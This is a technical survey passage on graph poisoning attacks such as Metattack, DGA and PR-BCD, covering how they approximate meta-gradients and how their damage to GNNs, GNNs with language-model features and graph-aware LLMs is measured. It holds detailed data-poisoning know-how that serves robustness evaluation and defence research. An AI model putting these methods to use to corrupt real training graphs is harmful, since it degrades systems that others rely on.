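The result applies to a greedy attack with cross-entropy, and other attacks that ignore training can do more damage. But someone who runs Metattack with constant weights, perhaps because of a misplaced line of code, could easily conclude that a fragile model is robust.

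### Adding up gradients during training

The summed-gradient heuristic tries to keep some information about training without unrolling it. Zügner and Günnemann adapted it from Nichol and Schulman's work on few-shot learning, where the goal is to find starting weights from which a model quickly learns new tasks. The exact gradient for the starting weights would require unrolling. Nichol and Schulman instead move them towards the point where training ended. Since each training step subtracts $\alpha$ times the gradient,

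$$\theta_0-\theta_T=\alpha\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t),$$

so adding up the ordinary gradients gives the direction of the move.

Zügner and Günnemann replace the derivative with respect to the weights by one with respect to the graph, and allow a mixture of two losses:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{dA}\approx\sum_t\left[\lambda\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A)}{\partial A}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{self}}(\theta_t,A)}{\partial A}\right].$$

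Each derivative treats $\theta_t$ as a constant. The version with $\lambda=1$ is A-Meta-Train, $\lambda=0$ gives A-Meta-Self, and $\lambda=0.5$ gives A-Meta-Both.

The original justification does not carry over, because training moves the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_T$ but never changes $A$, so the new sum is not the distance between two graphs. Zügner and Günnemann accept that the formula has no direct connection to the exact meta-gradient. Their intuition is that it finds the graph changes that raise the loss most, on average, over training.

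The three-node example shows what the heuristic can detect. The weight is 0 before the single training step and 0.5 after it. At 0, neither link affects either node's loss. At 0.5, the link 1–3 raises node 1's loss with a slope of $(0.5-1)\times0.5\times(-0.8)=0.20$, and the link 2–3 raises node 2's loss with the same slope. These slopes give the following scores:

| Score | Link 1–3 | Link 2–3 |
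|---|---|---|
| Exact meta-gradient of node 2's loss | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| First-order approximation | 0 | 0.20 |
| A-Meta-Train | 0.20 | 0 |
| A-Meta-Self | 0 | 0.20 |
| A-Meta-Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A-Meta-Both correctly ranks the two links as equal, but partly by luck. It scores link 1–3 on how much harder the link makes node 1 to fit, but the link damages node 2 by changing the learned weight. A-Meta-Self misses link 1–3 completely, however many training steps it includes.

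Zügner and Günnemann set out the heuristic attack as Algorithm 2:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and record its pseudo-labels, as in Metattack.
2. Draw new random weights $\theta_0$, compute the gradient of the mixed loss with respect to $A'$, and use it to start a running total.
3. Take one training step on the known labels.
4. Cut the new weights off from their history, so that later derivatives treat them as constants.
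5. Compute the gradient of the mixed loss at the new weights and add it to the total.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the surrogate has trained for $T$ steps.
7. Multiply the total by $1-2A'$, flip the permitted pair with the highest score, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The attacker can overwrite the old weights at each step, so memory falls to order $N^2$. The time stays at order $T\cdot N^2$ because every step still produces a gradient for every pair of nodes. In the implementation tested in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, the A-Meta-Self heuristic used 13.4 GB of memory on Cora instead of 22 GB but took 692 seconds instead of 172.

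The table shows the misclassification rate (%) of a GCN at a 5% budget. All rows use 100 training steps unless noted.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| First-order | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
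| A-Meta-Both, 10 steps | 21.6 | 31.6 | 17.8 |
| Meta-Self, 10 steps | 29.7 | 29.9 | 17.4 |

A-Meta-Train nearly matches Meta-Train on Cora-ML and beats it on Citeseer. Neither of the two heuristics, A-Meta-Train and A-Meta-Both, matches Meta-Self at 100 steps, and the gap widens as the budget grows. With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, A-Meta-Train reaches 28.1% and A-Meta-Both 24.6%, compared with 34.5% for Meta-Self.

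Small differences between the heuristics mean little. Zügner and Günnemann report 20.7% for A-Meta-Both on Cora-ML in their main experiments but 22.5% in a separate comparison at the same 5% budget, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. A-Meta-Train's rate in the separate comparison is 21.2%, so the order of A-Meta-Both and A-Meta-Train also reverses. For the smaller graphs, they report A-Meta-Self only in that comparison, with 21.8% on Cora-ML and 28.6% on Citeseer. They dropped it from the main experiments because A-Meta-Both did better.

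The PubMed experiment used A-Meta-Self with 30 training steps, which shows that the heuristic can run on a graph of nearly 20,000 nodes. However, its 2,216 flips raised the GCN's misclassification rate by only 2.6 points, from 13.8% to 16.4%. DICE's random flips raised the rate to 15.3%, more than half of that increase.

### Unrolling fewer steps

A simpler way to save time and memory is to keep the exact meta-gradient but train the surrogate for fewer steps. Training for 10 steps instead of 100 cuts both the training time and the memory needed for intermediate results to about a tenth.

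Zügner and Günnemann compared ten steps with 100 and got mixed results. On Cora-ML, Meta-Self was stronger with ten steps, producing a misclassification rate of 29.7% instead of 24.5%. On Citeseer and PolBlogs, it was about five points weaker with ten. The results also depended on the victim. When the victim was a classifier trained on DeepWalk, which learns a representation of each node from random walks and ignores the node features, ten steps produced a misclassification rate of 45.6% on Citeseer, while 100 steps had no effect. On PolBlogs, 100 steps were more effective, producing a rate of 59.0% compared with 16.8% for ten.

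Training the surrogate for fewer steps can help the attack because a shorter run gives a different gradient, not just a rougher estimate of the same one. After ten steps the surrogate is probably less confident, so the cross-entropy loss still has a useful slope at more nodes. The surrogate also depends more on its starting weights, which may explain the wide confidence interval on Cora-ML (plus or minus 2.2 points). A ten-step run takes little time, so a tester can run it alongside the usual attack and keep whichever does more damage.

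In truncated backpropagation, the attacker starts from trained weights and saves computation by passing the derivative back through only the last $k$ steps. In the three-node example, the fully trained weight equals 1, and strengthening the link 1–3 raises it at a rate of 0.8 if training continues to convergence. Differentiating through one step gives a rate of 0.4, two steps 0.6, and three steps 0.7. Each additional step halves the error because the factor $I-\alpha H$ is 0.5.

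Real networks have many directions in which the training loss is much flatter. If the factor is 0.99, ten steps recover only about 10% of the effect. A truncated gradient therefore works better when the damage comes through steep directions than when it comes through flat ones.

*Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) reports that a single training step is enough to guide its search, but for a different task. Its method protects the privacy of a training graph by building a replacement, starting with no edges and using meta-gradients to add them one at a time. A rough gradient might be accurate enough to build a useful graph but not to find the most harmful edge flips in an existing one.

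### Relaxing every edge at once

Differentiable Graph Attack (DGA), the method in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, trains the surrogate once, on the clean graph, to get weights $\theta$, instead of retraining from scratch for each flip. It then gives every pair of nodes a score for whether a link should exist and adjusts all the scores together.

In each round, DGA uses the scores to draw a sparse graph $\tilde A$ in which each node picks a few neighbours. It simulates poisoning with a single training step on that graph,

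$$\hat\theta=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\tilde A),$$

and then changes the scores to raise the attacker's loss at $\hat\theta$. The next round starts again from the same $\theta$. When the search ends, DGA compares the scores with the original graph, draws sets of $\Delta$ flips that favour the largest differences, and keeps the set with the best attack loss. One search therefore serves every budget.

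The gradient for each round has a direct term and a term for the effect of the single training step:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{d\tilde A}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L(\hat\theta,\tilde A)}{\partial\tilde A}-\alpha\,v^{\top}\frac{\partial}{\partial\tilde A}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\tilde A),\qquad v=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\hat\theta}.$$

DGA-FOA, the first-order version, drops the training term. DGA-FDA estimates it with finite differences. It moves the weights a small distance $\delta$ along $v$ in both directions and compares the gradients with respect to the graph:

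$$v^{\top}\frac{\partial}{\partial\tilde A}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\approx\frac{1}{2\delta}\left[\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta+\delta v,\tilde A)}{\partial\tilde A}-\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta-\delta v,\tilde A)}{\partial\tilde A}\right].$$

This takes two more ordinary gradients and no second derivatives.

The table compares the attacks at a 5% budget. Time and memory are for Cora on an NVIDIA RTX A5000, and the last three columns give a GCN's accuracy in percent.

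| Attack | Time (s) | Memory (GB) | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | – | – | 83.6 | 71.8 | 95.0 |
| DICE | – | – | 81.5 | 70.1 | 86.9 |
| Meta-Self | 172 | 22.0 | 75.5 | 66.9 | 76.4 |
| A-Meta-Train | 692 | 13.4 | 77.1 | 67.5 | 90.5 |
| A-Meta-Self | 692 | 13.4 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 92.2 |
| GraD | 176 | 23.5 | 82.3 | 70.7 | 88.7 |
| DGA-FOA | 15 | 1.6 | 78.1 | 66.9 | 87.0 |
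| DGA-FDA | 24 | 1.6 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 87.6 |

On Cora, DGA-FOA is about 11 times faster than Meta-Self and uses a fourteenth of the memory, but does 2.6 points less damage. On Citeseer, the two attacks tie. At a 1% budget, DGA-FOA does over two points more damage than Meta-Self on both graphs. On PolBlogs, it does no better than DICE and trails Meta-Self by more than ten points, so the paper's claim that DGA-FOA matches or approaches the best attack in eight of nine comparisons is overstated.

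The GraD row looks wrong because GraD barely affects Cora here, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 71.4% accuracy after the attack and Yoon and colleagues reported 76.8%. Using only the largest connected component can't explain the difference, because Yoon and colleagues did the same. The Meta-Self result on Cora is close to other published results, so the comparison between DGA and Meta-Self is more trustworthy.

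DGA-FOA did better than DGA-FDA in seven of nine comparisons. The effect through training may still be important, since a single step from the clean graph's weights may capture only a small part of it. DGA-FOA also works much better than Metattack's first-order baseline, which is more surprising because both drop the training term. DGA adjusts all the scores over many rounds and evaluates the loss after a training step on a changed graph, but the experiments do not test which of these makes the difference.

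DGA still stores a score for every pair of nodes, so its memory use also grows with $N^2$. On a graph of 170,000 nodes, the scores alone would take 115 GB.

### Updating random blocks of the matrix

Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), by Geisler and colleagues, does avoid the dense matrix. It is the block-sampling version of PGD that EvA was compared with, and it stores flip probabilities for only $b$ pairs at a time:

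1. Pick $b$ pairs at random and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the attacker's loss for these probabilities, take a step, and project the result onto the budget.
3. Keep the pairs with positive probabilities and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half are positive, drop the lowest so that half the block is new.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the probabilities that remain.
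5. Use the probabilities to draw graphs made of whole links, as Meta-PGD does.

Apart from what the GNN itself needs, memory grows with $b$ instead of $N^2$. A million flip probabilities take 4 MB. Running time also depends less on the size of the graph. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, PR-BCD took about 174 seconds to attack 50 single nodes on PubMed, and usually longer on the much smaller Citeseer.

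The drawback is that the search skips most pairs of nodes. A graph of 170,000 nodes has about 14 billion pairs, so 200 blocks of a million cover at most 1.4% of them. The attack can still work because it needs enough good flips, not the best ones. On small graphs, Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD did about as well as dense PGD over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, and on OGB-arXiv Akhondzadeh and colleagues increased it until the GPU ran out of memory. They also suggest dividing the target nodes into groups and attacking one group at a time, which could be done with any of these attacks.

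Geisler and colleagues designed PR-BCD for evasion and used it in global attacks on graphs of up to 2.5 million nodes. An attacker can use it for poisoning in two ways.

It takes less time and memory to attack a model with fixed weights and then train a new model on the resulting graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues did this on OGB-arXiv with a block of one million pairs, 200 rounds of resampling and 50 of fine-tuning. The search doesn't account for training, and they report that on smaller graphs, attacks that take gradients through training almost always beat these transfer attacks. But transfer was stronger than they had expected, and sometimes beat Metattack when Metattack trained its model with Adam. They also mention alternating between updating the graph and updating the weights, which earlier work found to be weaker than simple transfer.

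The other way is to unroll training and compute the meta-gradient only for the pairs in the block. *Poisoning × Evasion* does this by combining PR-BCD with Meta-PGD. Very small blocks weakened the attack, but enlarging them helped little once the search could cover much of the matrix. The saving is smaller than in evasion because the unrolled steps still need memory for their intermediate results, and each step has to process the extra fractional links in the block. With a fixed amount of memory, a larger block therefore leaves room for fewer unrolled training steps.

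The largest graph in those unrolled experiments is PubMed, with 19,717 nodes, and no larger example stands out in the literature up to 2026. OGB-arXiv is more than eight times larger, but Mujkanovic and colleagues poisoned it only by transfer. They suggest using few training steps to poison a graph of that size directly, and cite the ten-step results for Metattack.

### Which attacks differentiate through training

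Papers use the term "meta-gradient" for different computations. Zügner and Günnemann call the summed-gradient heuristic an approximate meta-gradient, although it never differentiates through a training step, while *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* uses the term for a gradient through one step. An attack that retrains after every flip does not necessarily differentiate through training, because the first-order baseline retrains too.

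| Attack | Training steps in the derivative | When the surrogate trains |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Train, Meta-Self | All | For every flip |
| Metacon | All | For every flip |
| GraD | Probably all | For every flip |
| AtkSE | Probably all | For every flip |
| Meta-PGD | All | In every search round |
| PR-BCD with Meta-PGD | All, for pairs in the block | In every search round |
| DGA-FDA | One, by finite differences | Once, plus one step per round |
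| DGA-FOA | None | Once, plus one step per round |
| A-Meta-Train, -Self and -Both | None | For every flip |
| First-order | None | For every flip |
| PR-BCD with transfer | None | Once, before the search |

Measurements suggest that GraD takes its gradient through training, although its equations, read literally, describe a first-order attack. Liu and colleagues write the gradient as that of a properly trained surrogate, with no sign that the weights depend on the graph. But GraD takes about as long as Meta-Self and uses slightly more memory, whereas an attack that ignored training would need much less of both. It also shares Metattack's strong preference for labelled nodes, which comes from the training term. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* describes both GraD and AtkSE as accumulating gradients through training. This description is the main evidence for AtkSE, so its entry is less certain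 than GraD's.

Anyone running an attack can check in the code whether the gradient passes through training. In PyTorch, a common neural network library, standard optimisers update the weights without recording how they depend on the graph. Code that unrolls training therefore normally computes the weight updates explicitly and uses `create_graph=True` for each training gradient. Calling `detach` between training and the attacker's loss stops the gradient from flowing back through training.

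One can check numerically, without reading the code, whether an attack differentiates through training. The check computes the attacker's loss on one unlabelled node, then examines the score of a pair that includes a labelled node and lies at least four links away from the unlabelled one. With a two-layer GCN, changing that pair cannot directly affect the prediction, so the pair's score should be exactly zero if the attack treats the weights as constants. The score will generally be nonzero if the derivative passes through training.

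## Measuring the accuracy lost on citation graphs

Zügner and Günnemann measured the damage from Metattack as the misclassification rate on the unlabelled nodes of Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs. They made five random splits of each graph into 10% labelled and 90% unlabelled nodes. For each split they ran the attack and trained every victim model ten times on the poisoned graph, so each published rate is an average over 50 trained models. The victim trains on the same labelled nodes that the attacker knew about, which probably helps the attack, since nearly all of Metattack's flips touch a labelled node.

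The published rates come with 95% confidence intervals from bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results at random. But the 50 models were trained on only five poisoned graphs, and models trained on the same graph tend to make the same mistakes. If the bootstrap treated all 50 as independent, the intervals are too narrow. A one-point difference between two attacks is therefore weak evidence that one is stronger.

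### Meta-Self against a GCN

The table gives the misclassification rate of a GCN, in per cent.

| Graph | Clean | Meta-Self, 1% | Meta-Self, 5% | Meta-Self, 10% | DICE, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6 | 17.0 | 24.5 | 34.5 | 19.5 |
| Citeseer | 28.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 29.7 |
| PolBlogs | 6.4 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 26.1 | 14.4 |

At a 1% budget, the confidence intervals for both attacked citation graphs overlap those for their clean versions, so we can conclude almost nothing about either graph from a test this small. On Cora-ML, the damage then grows faster than the budget. Among the 2,529 unlabelled papers, 80 flips cause about 10 extra errors, 399 flips cause about 200, and 798 flips cause about 450.

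On PolBlogs, by contrast, a 1% budget already adds five points, while going from 5% to 10% adds less than four. The graph has 1,222 blogs and 16,714 links, so 5% of its edges is 836 flips, or 0.68 per node. The same percentage gives the attacker 0.14 flips per node on Cora-ML and 0.09 on Citeseer. This matters when comparing graphs at equal percentages, because the attacker gets far more flips for each prediction on a dense graph.

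On Cora-ML, the attack raises the GCN's misclassification rate from 16.6% to 24.5%, so accuracy falls by about 8 percentage points, from 83.4% to 75.5%. People often quote this result as "48%". Zügner and Günnemann report a relative increase of up to 48% in the misclassification rate, which is the rise divided by the original 16.6%. The same change is a 9.5% relative drop in accuracy. Relative increases in error depend heavily on the clean model. The same calculation gives 21% for Citeseer and about 250% for PolBlogs, where the clean GCN makes few mistakes. Reporting both clean and poisoned accuracy avoids the confusion.

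Letting the attacker change words as well as links did not strengthen the attack. On Citeseer, Zügner and Günnemann let Meta-Self choose whichever change had the higher score, with the same total budget of 10%. The GCN's misclassification rate was 37.2%, slightly below the 38.6% from changing links alone. They suggest this is because a changed word counts as much against the budget as a changed link but probably does less harm.

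### Random flips as a control

Any set of bad links would cause some of this damage, however the attacker chose them. DICE measures that part, because it uses the true classes but doesn't search for the most harmful pairs.

At a 10% budget on Cora-ML, DICE adds 2.9 points to the GCN's misclassification rate and Meta-Self adds 17.9. On Citeseer, the increases are 1.2 and 10.1 points. Most of the damage on the citation graphs therefore comes from Meta-Self's choice of edges. On PolBlogs, DICE adds 8.0 points and Meta-Self adds 19.7, so random flips produce about 40% of Meta-Self's increase.

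DICE is an imperfect control because it uses about half its budget to remove edges, whereas Metattack mostly adds them, and additions and removals may not do equal harm. A stricter control would add and remove edges in the same proportion as the attack being tested.

Nettack is a stronger baseline but much slower. Zügner and Günnemann turned it into a global attack by picking a random unlabelled node for each flip and using Nettack to attack that node. With 5% of edges flipped on Citeseer, this raised the GCN's misclassification rate to 31.9%, about halfway between the clean rate and Meta-Self's. On the other two graphs, it did not finish within three days.

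### Transfer to other models

Besides the GCN, Zügner and Günnemann attacked Column Networks (CLN), which also pass information between linked nodes, and the DeepWalk classifier, which ignores the word features. The table shows misclassification rates, in per cent, at a 5% budget.

| Graph | CLN, clean | CLN, DICE | CLN, Meta-Self | DeepWalk, clean | DeepWalk, DICE | DeepWalk, Meta-Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
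| Cora-ML | 17.3 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 28.1 |
| Citeseer | 28.3 | 29.1 | 32.2 | 34.8 | 39.1 | 34.6 |
| PolBlogs | 7.6 | 11.2 | 17.9 | 5.3 | 10.2 | 59.0 |

The attack always harms CLN, but less than it harms the GCN. On Cora-ML, the misclassification rate rises by 3.0 points for CLN and 7.9 for the GCN, and with a 10% budget the increases are 5.6 and 17.9 points.

DeepWalk gives the most extreme results in both directions. On Citeseer, Meta-Self has no effect on it, while DICE's random flips add more than four points to its error rate. On PolBlogs, the classifier is wrong 59% of the time, which is worse than random guessing between the two classes. This could happen if the labelled blogs gained so many links to the other side that DeepWalk placed them among their opponents, since the regression would then learn the classes the wrong way round. Zügner and Günnemann did not test this.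 A poisoned graph's effect on one model is a poor predictor of its effect on another.

### An attacker who sees part of the graph

All these results are for an attacker who sees every node and edge. For the subgraph attack mentioned in the previous section, Zügner and Günnemann started from the labelled nodes and added randomly chosen neighbours until they had 30% of the graph.

When the attacker saw only part of the graph, the attack lost most of its strength against a GCN but kept more against CLN. At a 10% budget, CLN misclassified 20.8% of nodes on Cora-ML, compared with 22.9% when the attacker saw the whole graph, and 31.4% on Citeseer, compared with 35.3%.

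Even in the setting that Zügner and Günnemann call highly restricted, the attacker knows every labelled node and its label. On Cora-ML the subgraph has 843 papers, 30% of the total, including all 281 in the training set. Metattack makes most of its changes around labelled nodes, so an attacker who saw a random 30% of the papers, and therefore knew only about 84 of the labelled ones, would probably do less damage.

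### The model that ignores edges

Whether a poisoned accuracy of 65% is acceptable depends on what the victim could have achieved without the graph. An attacker who changes only edges cannot affect a model that never uses them, so that model's accuracy is the same at every attack budget, and the victim can always use it instead.

On Citeseer, Zügner and Günnemann trained a logistic regression on the papers' words alone. It was less accurate than the GCN and CLN on the clean graph, but more accurate than both once the attack had changed 5% of the edges. Given the rates above, its accuracy must be between about 68% and 71%. The links therefore add less than four points to a GCN's accuracy on clean Citeseer, so an attack that lowers accuracy by six points takes away more than the links added.

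Comparing the GNN with an edge-free model is valid only if both use the same features and labelled nodes. The comparison has little meaning on PolBlogs, where the nodes have no features and a model without edges would do no better than guessing.

Mujkanovic and colleagues built this reference line into a single score, the relative area under the curve (RAUC). For each budget $b$, they take the accuracy $c(b)$ left by the strongest attack they found, counting attacks with smaller budgets so that the curve never rises. Let $a$ be the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network trained on the features alone, and $b_0$ the budget at which the curve falls to $a$. Then

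$$\mathrm{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a\big)\,db.$$

The rescaled result is 0% for the edge-free model and 100% for a perfect classifier. The area is computed only up to a budget of $b_0$ because discarding the graph is the better defence beyond that.

In the 2019 results for Cora-ML, the GCN's accuracy is 83.4% on the clean graph, and Meta-Self lowers it to 83.0%, 75.5% and 65.5% at budgets of 1%, 5% and 10%. Suppose a model that ignores edges reached 70%. Straight lines between the GCN's results cross 70% at a budget of 7.75%, and the area between them and the 70% line up to that budget is $13.2+37.0+7.6=57.8$ before rescaling.

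A defended model that stayed at 74% accuracy at every budget would have an area of 40 up to a budget of 10% and 60 up to 15%. Its area would be smaller than the GCN's with the first cutoff and slightly larger with the second. Mujkanovic and colleagues introduced RAUC partly to avoid choosing a maximum budget, but the choice is still necessary when a model's accuracy never falls to the reference line. Publishing the whole curve along with the score solves this problem.

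### Why papers disagree about the same attack

The 2019 paper and the GraD paper both report results for Meta-Self on Citeseer with a 5% budget and 10% of the nodes labelled. After the attack, a GCN had 65.4% accuracy in the first paper and 60.4% in the second. The table lists these results with others for the same attack and budget.

| Graph | Source | Part of the graph | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy | Points lost |
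|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Zügner and Günnemann | Largest component | 71.5 | 65.4 | 6.1 |
| Citeseer | *Everything Perturbed All at Once* | Largest component | 71.8 | 66.9 | 4.9 |
| Citeseer | Liu and colleagues | Whole | 69.9 | 60.4 | 9.5 |
| Cora | *Everything Perturbed All at Once* | Largest component | 83.6 | 75.5 | 8.1 |
| Cora | Liu and colleagues | Whole | 81.7 | 75.8 | 5.9 |
| Cora-ML | Zügner and Günnemann | Largest component | 83.4 | 75.5 | 7.9 |
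| Cora-ML | Liu and colleagues | Whole | 84.0 | 76.2 | 7.8 |

Of the five-point gap on Citeseer, 1.6 points come from lower clean accuracy and 3.4 from larger loss under attack. The most obvious difference is the graph. The attack can make more flips on the whole graph (237 instead of 188) but fewer per paper, so a larger budget does not explain the larger loss.

The papers outside the largest component may be easier targets. A GCN classifies a paper with no links entirely by its own words, and one added link halves the weight of those words. Yoon and colleagues, who also used the largest component, got 65.9%, close to the 2019 figure. But on Cora, accuracy fell less on the whole graph than on the largest component, so there is no simple way to convert results from one version to the other. The teams also ran different code.

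Cora and Cora-ML are also easy to confuse. Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,429 links and 1,433 word features, while the full version of Cora-ML that Liu and colleagues use has 2,995 papers, 8,416 links and 2,879 features. Several results tables in the 2019 paper label the Cora-ML columns "Cora", so a reader can easily attribute their numbers to the wrong graph. Results also vary on the same graph. Peng and Xu's GCN had 80.6% accuracy on Cora-ML under Meta-Self at 5%, about five percentage points higher than in the 2019 paper.

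The share of labelled nodes matters because Metattack concentrates its flips on them. A 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 1.4 flips per labelled node if 10% of the nodes have labels, but only 0.24 if 60% do. Some papers also set nodes aside for validation. Mujkanovic and colleagues, for example, use 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.

Validation nodes allow early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on those nodes no longer improves. In the three-node example, the same added link did no harm after 11 training steps but enormous harm after 100, so early stopping can change the measured damage in ways that are hard to predict. The tester can easily check the effect by training the victim with and without early stopping on the same poisoned graph, without rerunning the attack.

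The victim's other settings also affect the measured loss. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that many defences did badly with their published settings, so they tuned each one to be more robust without losing clean accuracy. They tuned the plain GCN in the same way. If a tuned defence were compared with an untuned GCN, any improvement from tuning would be attributed to the defence.

### Results since 2024

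In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction*, Wu, Chow and colleagues (2024) ran seven global attacks with the DeepRobust library. Besides Cora and PubMed, they used CS, a co-authorship network of computer scientists. The table shows a GCN's percentage accuracy after Metattack.

| Graph | Clean | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.06 | 81.26 | 74.46 | 71.22 |
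| PubMed | 86.15 | 84.95 | 78.07 | 62.78 |
| CS | 92.43 | 88.49 | 82.25 | 76.95 |

The Cora result at a 5% budget is within about 1.5 points of the earlier ones, so different implementations of the attack give similar results on that graph. Testing only one budget could mislead readers about which graph loses more accuracy. At 5%, Cora loses more than PubMed (9.6 points against 8.1), but at 10% it loses less (12.8 against 23.4).

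The PubMed figures are much worse for the victim than the 2019 ones, in which an approximate attack at 5% lowered a GCN's accuracy by only 2.6 points. Wu and colleagues call their attack "Mettack", which can refer to versions with either loss and with exact or approximate gradients. They also describe the attacker as black-box, although most papers would call its knowledge gray-box.

The attack also transferred unevenly to the other victim models. At 5% on CS, a GCN lost 10.2 points of accuracy, GraphSAGE 4.0 and a GAT 2.8. GNNGuard, a defence that gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes, lost 0.4 points on CS and none on PubMed. On Cora, however, it lost 4.3 points and ended less than two points above the plain GCN.

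Changes the victim makes to the graph before training can matter even more. Wu and colleagues cut the poisoned graphs to about a third of their original size, either by deleting edges or by merging nodes into groups. On PubMed, the GCN's accuracy was 78.1% after Metattack alone. Two of the four edge-deletion methods brought it back to about 86%, but another lowered it to 64%. All six node-merging methods lowered it, one of them to 45%. When the graph had been poisoned with DICE instead, accuracy after merging was at least 82%, so the detail lost in merging cannot by itself explain the drop.

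### Models that use language-model features

*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) tests GNNs whose node features come from language models instead of word counts or simple word vectors. Its main results for Metattack use a budget of 20%. The table gives a GCN's accuracy under this attack, with the relative drop from its clean accuracy in brackets, both in per cent. Tape-arxiv23 is a citation graph of computer science papers from 2023 onwards, which the language models are unlikely to have seen in training.

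| Source of the features | Cora | PubMed | Tape-arxiv23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts or word vectors | 74.6 (7.9) | 74.1 (14.0) | 51.0 (11.6) |
| E5-Large, a small language model | 80.6 (4.5) | 84.7 (9.0) | 70.0 (4.2) |
| TAPE, which adds explanations from GPT-3.5 | 78.0 (4.6) | 84.9 (8.8) | 71.3 (4.2) |
| LLaMA-2 | 77.4 (5.2) | 73.1 (16.9) | 64.8 (9.4) |
| KEA, which adds key terms from GPT-3.5 | 77.0 (8.5) | 77.7 (12.6) | 62.1 (9.8) |

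Better features usually help. With LLaMA-2 features on PubMed, however, the GCN is less accurate and more sensitive to the attack than with simple features. On Cora, KEA features give higher accuracy after the attack than simple features do, but the attack removes a larger share of the original accuracy.

The attack leaves the text alone, so a model that can classify a paper from its text has less to lose when the edges are corrupted. The same text features also raise the accuracy of a model that ignores edges. A GCN that keeps 80.6% accuracy on Cora may therefore be doing better or worse than a model that uses the same E5-Large features without the graph. Only a comparison with such a model can show whether the GNN is robust or most of its accuracy comes from the text.

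These results also show that the budget alone is a poor guide to how much accuracy an attack removes. The GCN with simple features keeps 74.6% accuracy on Cora with a 20% budget, almost exactly what Wu and colleagues report with 5%. Its clean accuracy works out at about 81%, so it lost 6.4 points under a budget four times as large, compared with 9.6 points in Wu and colleagues' results.

In other systems, the language model makes the prediction itself. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these systems by changing 10% of the edges. LLaGA turns a node's neighbourhood into a fixed-length sequence for the language model, and GraphPrompter encodes the neighbourhood with a GNN. In both, the language model stays frozen, and training adjusts the parts that translate the graph into input for the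 language model.

Poisoning with Metattack lowered LLaGA's accuracy from 89% to 79% on Cora, from 71% to 63% on Citeseer and from 90% to 89% on PubMed. GraphPrompter lost about five points on both Citeseer and PubMed. When Olatunji and colleagues trained on the clean graph and applied the changes only at prediction time, LLaGA's accuracy on Cora fell to 44%.

They conclude that poisoning has a limited effect on such systems, but their evidence is weak. They labelled 60% of the nodes for training, six times the usual share, which gave the attacker far fewer flips per labelled node. They also repeated each experiment only three times, and LLaGA's clean accuracy on Cora had a standard deviation of seven points. Testing a plain GCN on the same split would have shown how much of the resilience came from the language model.

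Metattack is still a standard test for new defences, and some papers now use far larger budgets. Xue and colleagues (2026) poison graphs at budgets of 25% and 50%. The accuracy of their GCN on Citeseer falls from 73.2% to 57.5% at the smaller budget and 41.2% at the larger, while their own defence, which removes suspicious edges, stays at about 70% at both. In the 2019 tests, a 5% budget was already enough to make a GCN on Citeseer less accurate than a model that ignores the edges. Beating a plain GCN at 50% is therefore very easy, and a defence should have to beat a model that ignores the graph.

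### Upper bounds and certificates

An attack gives an upper bound on robustness. If Metattack leaves a model with 75% accuracy at a 5% budget, then the worst possible set of flips within that budget leaves it with at most 75%, and possibly far less.

SVD-GCN, a defence that replaces the graph with a simplified approximation before training, shows how loose the bound can be. In tests by Xue and colleagues, its accuracy on Cora-ML was still 74.7% after Metattack changed 25% of the edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed an attack around the approximation and brought its accuracy below 24% with a budget of 2%. Across the seven defences they studied, attacks tailored to the defence lowered the area scores by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a plain GCN, and almost half of the defences were less robust than the GCN. GNNGuard was one of the seven. Its perfect score on PubMed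 in tests by Wu and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, because the attackers in those tests did not know the defence.

A certificate proves that some predictions cannot change, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case accuracy. An attack on the same model with the same budget gives an upper bound. Certifying against poisoning is much harder than certifying a fixed model, because the proof has to cover every model that training could produce from every permitted graph.

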